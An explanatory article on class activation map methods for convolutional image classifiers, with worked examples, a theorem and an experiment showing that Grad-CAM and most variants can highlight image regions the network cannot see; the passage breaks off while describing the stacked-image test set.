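# Testing whether class activation maps highlight image regions the network cannot see

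## What does a class activation map show, and how is it computed?

A class activation map (CAM) is a heatmap that marks the parts of an image a neural network based its classification on. If a network labels a photograph "tiger cat", the map should be hot over the areas that raised the score for that label and cold elsewhere. People use CAMs to find out whether a classifier relies on the object or on something incidental. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, cite networks that relied on incidental features, recognising horses by a copyright watermark and pneumonia by a metal token.

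*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced class activation mapping (CAM). *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 papers that generate, refine, evaluate or analyse these maps, excluding the many that only use them. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) describes CAM and its variants as the dominant family of heatmap methods, and one variant, Grad-CAM, as a standard baseline.

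A convincing heatmap can highlight parts of an image that had no effect on the network's answer. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network whose answer could not depend on the bottom of the image, and most of the CAM variants they tried still highlighted that area. To understand how this can happen, we need to know how the maps are computed, which takes some background on the networks.

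### From pixels to a class score

A convolutional neural network that classifies images has two parts. The first is a series of convolutional layers, each with a set of filters, which are small grids of numbers learned in training. The first layer slides each filter across the image, multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values beneath them at each position, and adds up the products. The sums form a grid called a feature map, whose values are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers do the same to the feature maps of the layer before. Between layers, the network applies ReLU (the rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative value with zero, and at some points it shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small block.

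VGG16, a classifier common in this literature, takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, and its convolutional part ends with feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. Networks of this type typically have hundreds of feature maps at that stage. The cells keep the layout of the image, so a cell at the top left responds to something at the top left of the picture. A cell's receptive field is the set of pixels that can influence it. Receptive fields grow with depth because each layer draws on a neighbourhood in the layer below. In the last convolutional layer they overlap heavily, since a cell that corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels depends on a much wider area around it.

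Everything after the last convolutional layer is the head. In VGG16 the head has three fully connected layers, where each output is a weighted sum of all the values in the previous layer, with learned weights. Many newer networks have a shorter head, which replaces each feature map with its mean (global average pooling) and passes the means through one fully connected layer. Both kinds of head produce one number per class, the class score. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

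The gradient of the class score with respect to a value in a feature map is the rate at which the score would change if that value rose slightly. Standard software computes gradients by working backwards from the score through the head. The result is a grid of gradients for each feature map, with one gradient per cell.

### The original class activation map

Zhou and colleagues started from the short head, with global average pooling and one linear layer. Write $A_k(i,j)$ for the value of feature map $k$ at location $(i,j)$, $Z$ for the number of locations, $w_k$ for the weight that connects the mean of map $k$ to the class in question, and $b$ for a constant. The class score is then

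$$S = b + \sum_k w_k \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j) \right).$$

Both operations are sums, so their order does not matter:

$$S = b + \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} M(i,j), \qquad M(i,j) = \sum_k w_k A_k(i,j).$$

The grid $M$ is the class activation map. Up to the constant, its mean is the class score, so each cell of $M$ records what that location added to the score or took away from it. (Zhou and colleagues wrote the pooling as a plain sum and set $b$ to zero, which makes the score equal to the total of the map.)

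For example, suppose a network has two feature maps of four cells each. The first has a 4 at the top left and zeros elsewhere, and the second has a 2 in each bottom cell and zeros above, so both have a mean of 1. If the weights for "cat" are 3 and −1 and the constant is zero, the score for "cat" is 3 − 1 = 2. The class activation map has 12 at the top left, 0 at the top right and −2 in each bottom cell. Its mean is also 2, because for this kind of head CAM splits the score exactly among locations.

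The split is exact for cells of the feature map, but users want to look at pixels. The last step therefore enlarges the small grid to the size of the image and overlays it. This assumes that a cell's value belongs to the block of pixels directly beneath it, although the cell's receptive field extends beyond that block.

The method's main drawback is that it only works with the short head. To apply it to three well-known classifiers, Zhou and colleagues had to remove the fully connected layers, add global average pooling and train the altered networks further. In most cases, accuracy fell by one or two percentage points. VGG's top prediction was wrong for 33.4% of validation images, up from 31.2%.

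### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this restriction by reading the weights from gradients. Their procedure works on a trained network as it stands:

1. Run the image through the network, and keep the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and the class score $S$.
2. Compute the gradient of $S$ with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients of each feature map over all its locations. The mean is that map's weight:

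$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S}{\partial A_k(i,j)}.$$

4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add up the results, and apply ReLU:

$$L(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k A_k(i,j) \right).$$

5. Rescale the values to a fixed range and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because deeper layers respond to more meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects, but the fully connected layers after it lose the spatial layout. They applied ReLU to keep only the evidence in favour of the class. They reasoned that negative cells probably belong to other categories in the picture, and they found that without ReLU the maps sometimes highlighted more than the intended class. The score can be any output with a gradient, and they also produced maps for image captions and for answers to questions about a picture.

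On a network with the short head, Grad-CAM gives the same picture as CAM, apart from the negative values that ReLU removes. Draelos and Carin explain that pooling divides each weight equally among the cells, so the gradient is $w_k/Z$ at every location of map $k$, and averaging the gradients gives $w_k/Z$ again. In the toy case, the gradients are 3/4 throughout the first map and −1/4 throughout the second. Grad-CAM gives 3 at the top left and, after ReLU, zero in the other cells. Rescaling removes the constant factor of 4 between these values and CAM's.

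With a head like VGG16's, each cell in a feature map has its own connections to the next layer, so the gradients can differ from cell to cell. Averaging the gradients discards those differences.

### How the variants weight the feature maps

Nearly all later methods keep the form of Grad-CAM, a weighted sum of feature maps, and change only the weights. The weight can be a single number for a whole map (a global weight) or a matrix with a separate number for each location (element-wise weighting), as *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) notes.

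In the table below, $g_k(i,j)$ is the gradient of the class score at one cell. Most of the formulas follow the appendix of Taimeskhanov and colleagues. The LayerCAM formula comes from *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025), and the XGrad-CAM formula comes from *Cluster-CAM* (2023).

| Method | How it obtains the weight | Formula | The weight applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | Reads it from the linear layer after pooling | $w_k$ | Whole map |
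| Grad-CAM | Averages the gradients over the map | $\frac{1}{Z}\sum g_k(i,j)$ | Whole map |
| Grad-CAM++ | Passes the score through an exponential, then sums the positive gradients with coefficients $a_k(i,j)$ from second and third derivatives | $\sum a_k(i,j)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\partial e^{S}/\partial A_k(i,j)\right)$ | Whole map |
| XGrad-CAM | Averages the gradients, counting each in proportion to the feature-map value at its location | $\sum A_k(i,j)\,g_k(i,j) \,/ \sum A_k(i,j)$ | Whole map |
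| Score-CAM | Masks the image with the feature map, takes the class score minus that of a baseline image, and applies softmax across maps | $\mathrm{softmax}_k\left(S(x \odot H_k) - S(x_b)\right)$ | Whole map |
| Ablation-CAM | Sets the feature map to zero and takes the relative drop in the score | $(S - S_{\text{without } k})/S$ | Whole map |
| Opti-CAM | Searches for the weights whose combined map, used as a mask on the image, gives the highest class score | $\mathrm{softmax}(\beta^{*})_k$ | Whole map |
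| Eigen-CAM | Takes the first principal component of the feature maps, without gradients or class score | entry $k$ of the first singular vector | Whole map |
| HiResCAM | Uses the gradient at each location unchanged | $g_k(i,j)$ | Each location |
| LayerCAM | Uses the gradient at each location, with negative values set to zero | $\mathrm{ReLU}(g_k(i,j))$ | Each location |

Grad-CAM++ gives each feature map a single weight, although Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, describe their contribution as a pixel-wise weighting. The coefficients do vary by location, but the method applies them to the gradients and then sums the results over each map. They designed it to keep small patterns from fading. In their hypothetical example, three feature maps respond to parts of one object, over 15, 4 and 2 cells out of 80. Grad-CAM gives these maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80,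 so the smallest part nearly vanishes from the heatmap. The Grad-CAM++ coefficients bring the three to equal strength.

Researchers developed Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and Opti-CAM because gradients can be noisy or shrink to almost nothing in deep networks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, show an example in which the feature map with the highest Grad-CAM weight raised the class score least when they kept only the matching part of the image. Score-CAM enlarges each feature map to image size, scales its values to run from 0 to 1, multiplies the image by it, and runs the result through the network. A softmax over the resulting class scores gives the weight of each map. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM both need one run of the network per feature map, and according to Cai they typically take hundreds of times as much computation as the gradient versions.

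Eigen-CAM (Bany Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) differs from the other methods in that it does not use the class score, so its map is the same for every class. It factorises the output of the last convolutional layer by singular value decomposition and projects it on the first singular vector, the direction in which the features vary most. With one column per feature map, this projection is again a sum of maps with one coefficient each. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin present the method's independence from the class score as a strength. When they altered two images by an amount too small to notice but large enough to change VGG16's answer, Eigen-CAM's maps stayed almost identical while Grad-CAM's moved. This stability is useful for finding objects, but the map does not explain why the network gave its answer, since the answer changed and the map barely did. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions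 of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) also notes that Eigen-CAM does not reflect contribution to the class prediction.

Two kinds of methods for explaining image classifiers are older than CAM. Gradient-based methods propagate the gradient of the class score back to the input pixels and highlight the pixels with the most influence. Perturbation-based methods alter parts of the image and record how the prediction changes. Grad-CAM also uses gradients, but it propagates them only as far as the feature maps, which it multiplies by weights. For this reason, surveys such as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025) group it with CAM and list gradient-based methods separately.

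### Faithfulness and localisation

With so many variants, researchers need a way to judge heatmaps, and the literature has mixed up two standards. Faithfulness is how well a heatmap matches what the network computed, and localisation is how well it matches the object's location.

Draelos and Carin distinguish faithfulness from localisation using the example of a network that identifies trains by the tracks. A faithful heatmap for "train" would highlight the tracks, but it would score badly on localisation because the tracks lie outside the outline a human annotator drew around the train. A heatmap that neatly covered the train would score well but hide the network's reliance on the tracks, which is the flaw the user was looking for.

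The confusion persists partly because localisation is easy to measure. Large image collections come with boxes or outlines around the objects, but none comes with a record of which pixels a given network used. Draelos and Carin observe that if people could draw such a record by hand, nobody would need explanation methods. Cai similarly complains that Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, among others, conflate finding the object with explaining the decision.

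Attempts to measure faithfulness directly have usually compared one imperfect procedure with another. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of an image, recorded how much the score changed, and checked whether Grad-CAM highlighted the patches that changed it most. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They took this as evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful. It may be, but both correlations are low, and it is hard to tell why. The heatmaps may be inaccurate, or covering patches may be a poor test, since an image with a covered patch is unlike the images the network was trained on.

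### A region where the right answer is zero

The correct heatmap is partly known when some pixels cannot change the class score because every connection from them to the score is cut. These pixels form an unseen region. Their share of the score is zero, however the score is divided among the other pixels, so any heat on them is an error.

This test is appealing because it does not depend on a theory of importance. Researchers disagree about how to divide a score among pixels that work together, but the main proposals all assign zero importance to a region the network cannot see. Covering the region leaves the score unchanged, and the gradient there is zero. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a joint payoff among players by their average marginal contribution, is also zero. Cai lists the relevant axiom, which says that a "dummy player" who adds nothing to any coalition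 receives nothing.

In an ordinary network, one can often find pixels whose removal leaves the score of a particular image unchanged, but this is weaker than the "cannot" in the definition. Two parts of a picture may each be sufficient for the label, so removing either has no effect even though the network uses both. Cutting the connections rules out such cases, because the score then stays the same whatever the region contains. The definition refers to the class score rather than the probability because softmax combines the scores of all classes, so pixels that feed only the "dog" score could still change the probability of "cat".

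An experimenter can create an unseen region by setting to zero all the weights that connect part of the feature maps to the head. This region is smaller than the image area corresponding to the disconnected cells, because receptive fields overlap and a pixel near the boundary may still affect the score through a neighbouring cell that remains connected. The experimenter therefore has to trace the connections back layer by layer to find which pixels cannot affect the score.

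The unseen region must also contain a subject. A patch of blank sky would produce little activity in the feature maps, so even a faulty method might happen not to highlight it. Experimenters therefore use composite images, assembled from several pictures or generated for the purpose, with one subject where the network can use it and another in the unseen region. The convolutional layers process both subjects alike, and their feature maps respond to the second as readily as to the first, so only the weights can keep the second out of the heatmap.

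## Why can Grad-CAM highlight a region the network does not use?

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single global weight by averaging the gradients of the class score over all locations in the map. The gradients are exactly zero at locations that are not connected to the class score, so only the connected locations contribute to the weight. Grad-CAM then multiplies the whole feature map by that weight, including the disconnected part. Wherever the filter responded to something in the disconnected part, the product is not zero, and the heatmap can highlight that location.

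The grid of gradients already has zeros in the right places. The error arises when averaging replaces the grid with one number.

### A worked example

Suppose the last convolutional layer of a network produces two feature maps of four cells each, and the head is a single linear layer with a separate weight for every cell. The weights for the bottom row are zero, so the score cannot depend on that row:

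$$A_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad W_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad W_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The head multiplies each cell by its weight and adds up the products, so the class score is 4 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 2. The top-left cell adds 4, the top-right cell takes away 2, and the bottom row adds nothing.

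Because the head is linear, the gradient at each cell is simply the cell's weight. Averaging over the four cells gives global weights of 4/4 = 1 for the first map and −1/4 = −0.25 for the second. The Grad-CAM map is then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(1 \cdot A_1 - 0.25 \cdot A_2\right) = \mathrm{ReLU}\begin{bmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ 3 & -0.25 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The heatmap's highest value is in the bottom-left cell, in the row that the head does not use. That value is three times the value of the only cell that raised the score.

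Suppose the 3 in the first feature map becomes 30, as if something more striking had appeared in the unseen row. The score is still 2 and the global weights are still 1 and −0.25, but the bottom-left cell of the heatmap rises to 30. When the software rescales the map to a peak of 1, the top-left cell drops from 0.33 to 0.03, and a viewer would hardly notice it even though it produced the score.

Grad-CAM correctly leaves the bottom-right cell unhighlighted, but only because the second map's global weight is negative. If the head had +1 instead of −1, that weight would be +0.25 and Grad-CAM would highlight the cell too, even though the head still would not use it.

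The fault also occurs without gradients. Ablation-CAM, which does not use them, gives weights of 2 and −1 here. Its map after ReLU has 2 at the top left and 6 at the bottom left, which is the same as Grad-CAM's after rescaling. XGrad-CAM's weights are 1 and −2/3, and its map after ReLU is identical to Grad-CAM's. If the 3 becomes 30, XGrad-CAM lowers the first weight to about 0.13, but this scales down both cells of the left column equally, so the unseen cell still has 30 times the value of the seen one.

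### What a global weight measures

The global weight is a sensible measure of how the whole feature map affects the score. If every cell of the first map rose by 0.1, the score would rise by 0.4, which is 0.1 times the global weight times the number of cells. Selvaraju and colleagues similarly describe the weight as a partial linearisation of the rest of the network that captures how important a feature map is for a class. The problem arises when Grad-CAM uses the map's overall importance to identify which of its locations mattered.

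Draelos and Carin identified this problem in 2020. They point out that multiplying a feature map by a single number preserves the ratios between its cells and either keeps all their signs or flips them all. The weighted map therefore cannot show that the head relies heavily on one corner and ignores another. For a head with one linear layer, they also substitute the head's weights for the gradients in Grad-CAM's formula, which shows that the method averages weights that the network applies separately.

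A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so two cells whose receptive fields contain the same pixels have the same value in every feature map (leaving aside effects at the image border). Any method with global weights therefore gives both cells the same heat, whatever the weights are. If one copy of a dog lies where the network can use it and an exact copy lies in the unseen region, such a method must highlight both copies or neither.

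The error also shows up in the sum of the Grad-CAM values. Before ReLU, the four values in the example sum to 1 − 0.5 + 3 − 0.25 = 3.25, while the score is 2. The values are exactly how much each location contributes to the score of a different network, which does use the bottom row because its head has a weight of 1 in every cell of the first map and −0.25 in every cell of the second. If the original head weights all locations in a map equally, as it does after global average pooling, the two networks are the same and the problem disappears.

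Cai describes the same trade-off using game theory. He treats each location as a player and the class score as the payoff, and approximates the score using its gradient. A location's Shapley value is then its gradient times its feature-map value, summed over the maps. These values add up to the total payoff and satisfy the dummy-player axiom. Averaging the gradients may lose both properties, but it leaves the feature maps intact. Cai sees this as an advantage because the maps reliably preserve the layout of the image, while noisy gradients may not.

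This defence of averaging has some merit for deep heads, but it does not apply to the unseen region. Averaging reduces random errors, but the zeros in a disconnected part of the head are exact. Draelos and Carin think the averaging in Grad-CAM probably comes from the pooling step in the original CAM, where it does no harm.

The mechanism also affects networks without a disconnected part, but the effect is milder and harder to spot. Draelos and Carin traced the calculation for one photograph in a trained network with 512 feature maps. Averaging shifted emphasis to feature maps that happened to cover more of the object, and the heatmap spread beyond the locations the network had used. They offer this as a suggestion based on a single example.

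### A formula for the weight

How does the weight depend on the head when the head has several layers? Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked this out for a small network, which has one convolutional layer, ReLU, max pooling (keeping the largest value in each small block) and a head of fully connected layers with ReLU between them. Write $Z$ for the number of cells in a feature map before pooling and $P$ for the number after it. The Grad-CAM weight of feature map $k$ is

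$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{p=1}^{P} \; \sum_{\text{active paths from } p} \; \prod (\text{weights along the path}).$$

A path runs from a pooled cell $p$ through one unit in each hidden layer to the class score, and it is active if every hidden unit on it has a positive output after ReLU. Suppose a pooled cell feeds two hidden units with weights 2 and −1, and these feed the score with weights 3 and 5. The two paths have products of 6 and −5, so if both units are on, the cell contributes 1 to the sum. If the second unit is off for a given image, only the first path counts and the cell contributes 6. Max pooling does not change the sum, because the gradient for each block passes entirely to the cell that held its largest value.

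When a region is cut off, every path from its cells has a product of zero and adds nothing to the sum. The region also cannot switch hidden units on or off, so for this network the Grad-CAM weight depends only on the seen part of the image. Heat in the unseen region is this weight multiplied by a feature map that still responds to the region's contents.

With a single linear layer there are no hidden units, and the weight reduces to

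$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{p=1}^{P} W_k(p),$$

where $W_k(p)$ is the head's weight for cell $p$ of map $k$. It no longer depends on the image at all.

### A theorem about random networks

The example above uses numbers chosen to make the fault obvious. Taimeskhanov and colleagues wanted to know what happens without such a choice, and proved a result about networks with random weights, like those a network has before training begins. Their assumptions are as follows:

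- The input is a grayscale image with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white).
- The network has one convolutional layer with $K$ filters, followed by ReLU, max pooling and a single linear layer. None of the layers adds a constant.
- The pooled grid has an even number of rows, and the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the grid are zero.
- The filter values and the remaining weights of the linear layer are independent draws from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$.
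- There are more than 20 filters.

Let $m$ be the patch of the image beneath a filter when it computes the cell $(i,j)$, and let $\lVert m \rVert$ be the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Theorem 1 is a lower bound on the Grad-CAM heat at that cell, averaged over all random draws of the weights:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(i,j)\right] \;\geq\; \frac{K-20}{\sqrt{K}} \, \sqrt{\frac{P}{16\pi}} \; \frac{\tau^2}{Z} \, \lVert m \rVert .$$

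The right-hand side is positive for any patch that is not completely black, and this includes patches in the unseen region.

To put numbers in, take an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection, with 64 filters of 5 by 5 pixels, pooling over blocks of 2 by 2, and $\tau = 1$. Each feature map has 24 × 24 = 576 cells, and pooling reduces these to 12 × 12 = 144. The lower six rows of the pooled grid have no connection to the score. The upper six rows draw on the top 16 rows of pixels, because the filters reach a little below the halfway line, so the unseen region is the bottom 12 rows of the image. An all-white patch has $\lVert m \rVert = \sqrt{25} = 5$, and the bound is

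$$\frac{64-20}{\sqrt{64}} \times \sqrt{\frac{144}{16\pi}} \times \frac{1}{576} \times 5 \;\approx\; 5.5 \times 1.69 \times \frac{5}{576} \;\approx\; 0.081.$$

A uniform mid-grey patch gives half as much, and a black patch gives 0. For the black patch, the heat itself is exactly zero because a filter applied to zeros returns zero when the layer adds no constant. Convolutional layers in practical classifiers usually add one, so black areas may still produce heat there.

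### The proof

The filters and the linear layer both have random weights. The filters determine the feature maps, and the linear layer determines the global weights. The proof covers the linear layer first and then the filters, with figures for the white patch after each step.

1. **Hold the filters fixed.** Each global weight $\alpha_k$ is $1/Z$ times the sum of the $P/2$ weights in the connected half. A sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian, so $\alpha_k$ has mean 0 and variance $\tau^2 P / (2Z^2)$. In the example it is the sum of 72 weights divided by 576, and its standard deviation is about 0.0147.

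2. **Add up the weighted maps.** With the filters fixed, the feature-map values at the cell are constants. The heat before ReLU, $\sum_k \alpha_k A_k(i,j)$, is therefore also Gaussian with mean 0. Its variance is $\tau^2 P / (2Z^2)$ times $Y$, where $Y = \sum_k A_k(i,j)^2$ measures how strongly the filters respond to the patch.

3. **Apply ReLU.** If a Gaussian variable has mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, replacing its negative values with zero gives a variable with mean $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4s$. The average heat for fixed filters is therefore
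$$\frac{\tau\sqrt{P}}{2Z\sqrt{\pi}} \, \sqrt{Y},$$
which is about $0.00588\sqrt{Y}$ in the example.

4. **Let the filters vary.** The response of one filter to the patch is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2 \lVert m \rVert^2$, and ReLU sets it to zero half the time. The square of the result has mean $\tau^2 \lVert m \rVert^2/2$ and variance $\tfrac{5}{4}\tau^4 \lVert m \rVert^4$. Over $K$ independent filters, $Y$ has $K$ times that mean and $K$ times that variance. For the white patch these are 800 and 50,000.

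5. **Bound the average of $\sqrt{Y}$.** Taimeskhanov and colleagues know of no exact formula for it, so they use Chebyshev's inequality, by which a variable strays more than a distance $t$ from its mean with probability at most its variance divided by $t^2$. Setting $t$ to half the mean of $Y$ shows that $Y$ is at least half its mean with probability at least $1 - 20/K$. In the example, $Y$ is at least 400 with probability at least 0.6875. Counting all other cases as zero, the average of $\sqrt{Y}$ is at least 0.6875 × 20 = 13.75, and multiplying by 0.00588 gives 0.081.

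Only the last step requires more than 20 filters. With 20 or fewer, the bound is zero or negative and therefore uninformative, but the average heat is still positive, even with a single filter. The bound is also loose. Using a closer approximation of the average of $\sqrt{Y}$, the heat for the white patch is about 0.16, twice the guaranteed value.

### What the theorem establishes

Averaged over random networks, Grad-CAM gives positive heat to every active part of the image, whether or not the network uses it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM highlights all of these parts, and in slides for a talk on the paper they state the rule that it highlights an area if $\lVert m \rVert$ is greater than zero. This is too strong as a description of any one network. The heat before ReLU is symmetric about zero (step 2), so a given active location has about a half chance of being lit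 in a single random network. Reversing the sign of every weight in the linear layer makes a lit location cold. The average is positive because ReLU sets the negative values to zero and leaves the positive ones unchanged.

The same caution applies to their illustration with an MNIST digit. They set the lower weights to zero, drew the others at random and ran Grad-CAM, which highlighted some pixels the network could not see. This proves that the fault occurs, but with another draw of the weights, Grad-CAM might not have highlighted those pixels.

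But locations do not light up independently. They all share the same global weights, and after ReLU no feature-map value is negative, so the activation patterns at two locations may overlap or have nothing in common, but they can't be opposites. Two identical patches are either both lit or both unlit. Even two patches with no bright pixel in common are both lit in about 30% of random networks with many filters, compared with 25% if they were independent. So if a random network's heatmap shows anything in the seen half, it is more likely than not to show something at a given active location in the unseen half.

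The bound depends on the location only through the content of the patch, so it is the same in the seen and unseen halves, and Grad-CAM does not distinguish between them in these networks. Removing the mask confirms this. Each global weight then sums 144 weights instead of 72, and the average heat rises by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ at every location. Disconnecting half the grid therefore dims the heatmap evenly, and rescaling the map to a fixed range removes even that difference. For the same reason, the value 0.081 means little by itself. It matters more that the expected heat on a white patch is the same in both halves.

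Taimeskhanov and colleagues assumed Gaussian initial weights for mathematical convenience. Standard software often draws them from a uniform distribution instead, with a variance that depends on the layer's size, but this difference matters less than it might seem. A different variance only rescales the heat, and each global weight would still be close to Gaussian because it is a sum of many independent draws.

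A more serious restriction is that the network is untrained, so its class score has no relation to any class and nobody needs an explanation of it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues name the focus on initialisation as the main limitation of their analysis. They also acknowledge the restriction to a classification head with a single linear layer, and reply that such heads have been dominant since ResNet, a widely used family of classifiers from 2015. The reply is weaker than it seems, because the theorem requires a linear layer with separate weights for separate locations, and ResNet lacks these because it averages each feature map before the linear layer.

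### From random weights to trained ones

Taimeskhanov and colleagues give one theoretical reason to expect the theorem about initial weights to matter after training. They cite work showing that, in certain regimes, a network's weights stay close to their initial values throughout training. In those regimes, the theorem would also be roughly true of trained weights.

One of the works they cite is *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019). The width of a layer is its number of units, or of filters in a convolutional layer. In a very wide network, small changes to many weights can add up to a large change in the output, so no single weight has to move far. Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST digits for about 131,000 steps and measured how far the weights had moved relative to their starting size. This relative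 change shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the width in the first and last layers, and one over the width in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide network behaves throughout training like a linear approximation around its initial weights, and report that this approximation also predicts the behaviour of finite networks well, including some of practical design.

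Other researchers doubt that this regime explains the networks people actually use. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call it lazy training and argue that it results from the scale of the network's output rather than from width as such. By multiplying the output by a large factor, they could force ordinary image classifiers into the lazy regime and compare them with the same classifiers trained normally. They used widened versions of VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG16, and of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

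| Network | Test accuracy, normal training | Test accuracy, lazy training |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, widened | 89.7% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18, widened | 91.0% | 56.7% |

The lazy networks also did worse than two published methods that learn no features from the images, which reach 82.3% and 84.2%. Chizat and colleagues do not dispute that sufficiently wide networks become lazy, but they conclude that networks which perform well are far from that regime. The argument from initialisation is therefore weakest for the networks whose heatmaps people want to trust.

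The argument has a further gap, because the average of many weights can change greatly relative to its initial size even if each weight stays near its starting value. In the 28 by 28 example, a global weight depends on the sum of 72 random weights, which mostly cancel, so the typical size of the sum is only $\sqrt{72}\,\tau$, or about $8.5\tau$. If training shifts all 72 weights in the same direction by just $0.12\tau$ each, the sum shifts by about as much as its typical initial size. Training tends to produce such shifts. The gradient of the score with respect to a weight in the linear layer is the pooled feature-map value it multiplies, which is never negative. For a given feature map and class, each training image therefore moves all the weights at positions where the filter responded in the same direction.

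This weakens the theorem as a guide to trained networks, but Grad-CAM's fault does not depend on the theorem. After training, a feature map tends to have a positive global weight for "dog" if its pattern counted in favour of "dog" in the seen part of the training images. If a second dog then appears in the unseen region, it will mostly activate feature maps with positive weights, so the heat there should be positive much more often than half the time. An unseen subject from an unrelated class might produce no heat. A demanding test therefore puts the same kind of subject in both regions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did this with their trained network, and Grad-CAM highlighted the unseen region.

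## Does a trained network show the fault on stacked images?

The theorem about Grad-CAM covers untrained networks with random weights. To test whether a working classifier shows the same fault, Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a version of VGG16 that cannot use the bottom 54 of its 224 pixel rows. They gave it 200 pictures, each with one animal above another of the same kind, and applied eight CAM methods to its predictions. Every method except HiResCAM highlighted the bottom rows.

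### The masked VGG16

VGG16 normally ends its convolutional part with a pooling layer that shrinks the last feature maps from 14 by 14 cells to 7 by 7. Taimeskhanov and colleagues removed that layer, so the head of their network receives 256 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. The first fully connected layer has 4,096 units, each with its own weight for every cell of every map, which makes about 206 million weights. They held the roughly 132 million weights for the lower nine rows at zero throughout training, while the rest of the network learned as usual.

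All 1,000 class scores depend on the image only through this layer, so a region cut off here cannot affect any of the scores or the softmax probabilities computed from them.

The nine disconnected rows lie over the bottom 144 pixel rows, or 64% of the image. The part the network cannot see, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues call the dead zone, is only 54 pixel rows, or 24% of the image. It is smaller because receptive fields overlap, as one can check by working backwards from the five connected rows. Each 3 by 3 convolution draws on one more row below, and each pooling layer draws on two rows for every row it produces.

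| Stage, working backwards | Rows in the grid | Lowest row that can affect the score |
|---|---|---|
| Last feature maps | 14 | 5 |
| Before the last three convolutions | 14 | 8 |
| Before the fourth pooling layer | 28 | 16 |
| Before the next three convolutions | 28 | 19 |
| Before the third pooling layer | 56 | 38 |
| Before the next three convolutions | 56 | 41 |
| Before the second pooling layer | 112 | 82 |
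| Before the next two convolutions | 112 | 84 |
| Before the first pooling layer | 224 | 168 |
| Image, before the first two convolutions | 224 | 170 |

The receptive field of a cell in the last feature maps leads to the same answer. The field is 196 pixels tall, and the fields of neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart. A cell in the fifth row lies over pixel rows 65 to 80, and its field extends 90 rows further in each direction. The field therefore ends at row 170, and rows 171 to 224 cannot affect the cell.

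If the top $r$ rows of the feature maps stay connected, the network can see down to pixel row $16r + 90$. Cutting five rows would hide no pixels, and cutting seven, half the grid, would hide only 22 rows of pixels. Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore had to disconnect most of the grid to hide a quarter of the picture. If they had treated everything beneath the disconnected cells as unseen, they would have counted heat on pixel rows 81 to 170 as an error, although those pixels can change the network's answer.

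The mask costs the network a few points of accuracy. Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 classes, and trained a second copy without the mask for comparison. On photographs held back from training, the results were as follows:

| Network | Top answer correct | Correct class among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | 66.5% | 87.0% |
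| Unmasked | 71.5% | 90.4% |

(A figure caption in the paper attaches these numbers to the wrong networks, but the text has them in this order.) The unmasked copy is as accurate as the standard VGG16 in the PyTorch library, so removing the pooling layer did not reduce accuracy. The mask lowers accuracy only a little, so the masked network is still a competent classifier for the test. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the effect is small because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the centre, where the masked network can still see it.

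### The stacked images

Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of 100 pictures, with one picture for each of 100 classes. They drew the classes at random from the first 398 ImageNet labels, which are all animals.

Each STACK-MIX image combines two photographs of the same class from ImageNet's validation set, with the top 170 rows of one placed above the bottom 54 rows of the other. The composites were checked by eye. The join falls exactly at the edge of the dead zone, so the network sees only the first photograph.

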